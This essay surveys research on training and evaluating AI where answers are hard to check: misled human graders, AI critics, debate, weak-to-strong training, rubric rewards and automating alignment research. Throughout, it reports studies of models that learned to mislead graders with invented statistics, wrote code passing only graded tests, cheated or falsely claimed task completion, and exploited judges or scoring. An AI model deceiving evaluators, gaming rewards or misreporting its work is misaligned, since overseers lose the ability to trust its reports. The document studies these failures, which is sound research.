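Training raised the graders' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the second row, graders were less accurate than a coin toss after training, so a majority vote among them would probably have been even less accurate.

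Before training, the reading model often made errors that graders could spot, such as defending one answer and then concluding with the other. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. Faulty programs became harder to read, so graders relied on writing a few tests, which the programs passed. Graders spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

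When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem. The programming result is the least surprising, because the reward covered only two easy tests and models gained nothing by passing the other 32 or so. The models were also small, and the graders were in a hurry. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so slower and more expensive grading would have caught many of these errors.

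Later work found similar behavior with AI graders. In Liu's experiment, for example, a trained model learned to mislead several judges. Newer commercial models can also misreport their work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The latest models cheat much less in Gray Swan's scenarios, but those scenarios cover only cheating that researchers know how to recognize.

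### Critics that point out flaws

A person who can't find a flaw may still recognize it once somebody points it out, so an AI critic could make a weak grader stronger. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested the assumption that criticizing is easier than answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4 95.3% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it may overstate the weaker model's ability.

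In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference with the other two.

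The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions then fell by 7 to 10 points, which is the most useful improvement for training. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so developers can skip a longer exchange.

Whether this works on a judgment task probably depends on how easily the judge can check the criticism. If a critic points out that the baker's lease ends before the loan does, the judge can look at the lease, but if the objection is that the neighborhood won't support a second bakery, the judge has to guess or trust the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested only code and logic, and leave open whether the result extends to tasks without an automatic checker.

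So far, the results on judgment tasks are weaker. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) tested critics on about 1,500 proposals in machine learning. Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 54.3% accuracy and two Qwen models reached 49.9%. Training the larger Qwen model on about 11,000 AI-written critiques, and then with GRPO, raised its accuracy to 68.5%, but it still misjudged almost a third of the proposals.

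Training a critic also requires a way to score its criticism. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak model's critiques to improve a stronger model, but keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct answer, so the method needs an answer key. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), an AI judge instead decides whether the revised answer is better than the original. This removes the need for an answer key but brings back the judge's biases. If the judge overrates confident prose, the critic can earn reward by recommending more confident wording.

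### Debate between models

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument instead of solving the problem.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and roughly half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the debate experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that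 could easily be due to chance.

People therefore learned something from hearing both sides, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

AI judges benefited less, which matters because training would need AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a question, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

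Earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review suggest why results vary so much. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. On a judgment task, the judge often has all the information but lacks the skill to weigh it.

Debate may be more useful in training than these accuracy figures suggest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a procedure in which one player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. This reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another study that Carro and colleagues mention, training debaters with a weaker judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge.

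A debater can also mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way true evidence is framed can affect how a judge interprets it. If 70% of second bakeries survive, one debater can cite the survivors and the other can cite the 30% that fail. A judge who checks both figures will find them correct but may still form the impression the better debater wanted.

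### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training uses a grader that is worse at the task than the model being trained. The strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. This can work if the strong model already understands the task and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels then give it no pattern to learn. But if the weaker model always labels confident answers as correct, the strong model can learn to do the same.

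Researchers measure success by how far the training raises the strong model from the teacher's score toward its own full ability. If the teacher scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, and one trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points in the gap, or 75%.

Anthropic had people and AI agents work on this problem, using a student model about eight times the size of its teacher. Two researchers spent seven days refining the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

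The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that Anthropic hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the improvement vanished in production. A more basic difficulty is that the agents could improve their methods only because a server reported how much of the gap they had recovered, and calculating that takes correct labels. Without them, no one can tell whether the student has surpassed its teacher or copied its mistakes. Ye and Benton's method of updating a judge similarly needs an expert who can see what is wrong with the latest answers.

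### Rubrics for research plans

All of these difficulties arise in grading an AI's research plans. A plan can satisfy a checklist and still be mediocre, experts disagree about which of two plans is better, and a serious flaw may stay hidden until somebody runs the experiments.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to write such plans. For machine learning, they had an AI extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 published papers. One goal was to improve the documentation that AI models read before using software tools, and one of its criteria required a rule for when to stop revising.

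The model being trained, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of it, which was also given the criteria, graded its plans. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. The copy's grades could teach the model something because the criteria showed the copy what the paper's researchers had found necessary. Training used GRPO with eight plans per goal and penalized plans longer than 750 words.

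To test the result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans for 100 new goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan won |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
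| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, but found them less clear and needlessly complicated. The medical replies similarly became more complete but less concise, although the plans had a length limit, so the model could not simply write more. The average overall score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

The grader's mistakes help explain the complexity. After about 120 training steps, the model's self-assigned scores kept rising, but those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them. On cost and effort, the self-assigned scores rose while Claude's fell. The researchers found more superfluous detail in the later plans and used the version from step 100.

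Three frontier models also compared the plans that the experts had judged. The kappa between the models' majority vote and the experts' consensus was only 0.297. A jury like this can show that one model's plans are better on average, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two particular plans.

Goel and colleagues didn't carry out any of the plans. The 73.4% figure for likely results is therefore the experts' prediction, and a thorough-looking plan may rest on an idea that doesn't work. Each set of criteria also comes from a single paper, so it may penalize a different approach that would have succeeded. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary, which suggests that a minority of them have this problem.

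A developer with more money could run a sample of the machine learning plans and compare the outcomes with the grades. That would be the best available check on both the experts and the rubric. The same check in medicine could require years of trials.

### Can people trust AI with alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers hope AI can do much of this research, because AI could soon advance too quickly for human researchers to keep up. But if people can't judge the AI's research, they may accept a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

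In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number improved. In ordinary science, they can test ideas with experiments or check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work.

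Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that relies on experiments, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes deciding which dangers matter and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to find better ways to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. They could also put subtle errors into philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find the errors.

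Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies want to automate many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, so they will spend heavily on the problem of evaluating it. One reply is that they may not need to solve it, because real-world results eventually expose most bad work. Customers notice software that doesn't run, and a company notices when a marketing campaign brings in nobody. An investor who couldn't judge any of an AI manager's decisions could still reward it for its profits, after waiting a year in case fraud or lawsuits come to light.

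This is a strong reply for ordinary business, but it makes the outlook for alignment worse. Companies that can get by with delayed results have less reason to develop the methods that alignment research needs. Alignment researchers can't rely on delayed results, because the event that exposes their mistake could be the disaster they were trying to prevent. Carlsmith acknowledges that a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety case.

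Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the pessimistic case. They point out that most 19th-century physicists believed light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because being wrong about the aether was harmless and physicists could keep testing.

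Bowkis and colleagues also describe how overlapping evidence can be mistaken for independent evidence, an error that no reviewer could find by reading papers one at a time. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that a new model is safe. If the papers are independent and the odds start out even, they raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one. Methods such as debate can divide a large question into parts that people can judge, but the researchers argue that existing methods can't reliably combine parts that share an assumption.

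Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike argues that people don't have to align a superhuman AI directly. They only need to build an AI they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they can still understand work at that level. Leike adds that many parts of the field already have usable measurements and that decisions requiring research taste take up little of the team's time. But Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard judgment tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year.

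Experiments at Anthropic support the optimism about measurable problems. Claude found fixes for all ten alignment failures in one study and outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for the humans. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now designing good tests for AI researchers to work on. Designing them is largely the conceptual work that worried Carlsmith, since somebody has to decide whether a better score means a safer model. Developers can reasonably use AI to improve measurements they trust, but these results don't show that they can trust an AI's overall judgment that a system is safe.

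### Will judgment keep lagging behind checkable work?

Karpathy's view, like verifier's law, implies that AI will keep lagging at judgment because developers can't train it as efficiently. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in spring 2026 he used this view to explain why some AI could restructure an entire code base while a free voice assistant fumbled simple questions. This is weak evidence, because the voice assistant also ran on an older model.

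As of late 2026, the evidence for a lasting lag is mixed. Models have overtaken the professionals on GDPval, which no program can grade, and METR's results for the best models don't clearly show a widening gap between test scores and maintainers' approval. Models do very badly on GDPx, but much of that test is finding facts in thousands of files, and people can check facts. Karpathy's view explains well what developers can train directly, but not why models are now so good at many professional tasks that have no automatic checker.

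The essay *Infinite midwit* goes further, claiming that some of this skill can't be trained at all. It distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear answers, from subjective intelligence, which includes whatever makes writing feel alive. It argues that developers can't improve the subjective kind because they can't measure it, and that AI prose has remained lifeless while everything else about AI has improved.

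This is wrong as a general claim about judgment, because training only requires people to recognize quality, not define it, as the simulated robot's backflip showed. Meta's researchers strongly preferred their trained model's stories to the original model's, and Goel's experts preferred plans from a model trained on rubrics. The essay could still be right that no model writes as well as a very good author. Meta's researchers didn't test that, because their comparisons included no stories by people.

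Some expect good judgment to emerge from training on a widening range of checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that models' success at tasks such as writing isn't evidence for this, because people can grade ordinary writing well enough to train models on it directly. DeepSeek's results suggest that skill carries over unevenly, since training on checkable tasks improved R1's mathematics much more than its general answers.

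Forecasting is better evidence for this view. AI bots now match professional forecasters, and much of their improvement came from better general models. But forecasters eventually learn the outcome, so the result is weaker evidence about work that nobody ever scores.

Models' judgment may also improve without anyone noticing. In the study with 14 requirements, a pass-or-fail test would have missed most of the models' progress. On a task that nobody can grade, models could be getting better or worse now without anyone knowing.

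To test this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems solved after a model's training data ends. For instance, a researcher could find two competing plans that a laboratory has since carried out and ask successive models which one would work better. Experts who haven't seen the results could answer the same question. Comparing the answers with the results would show whether the models are improving and whether the experts are good enough to grade them.
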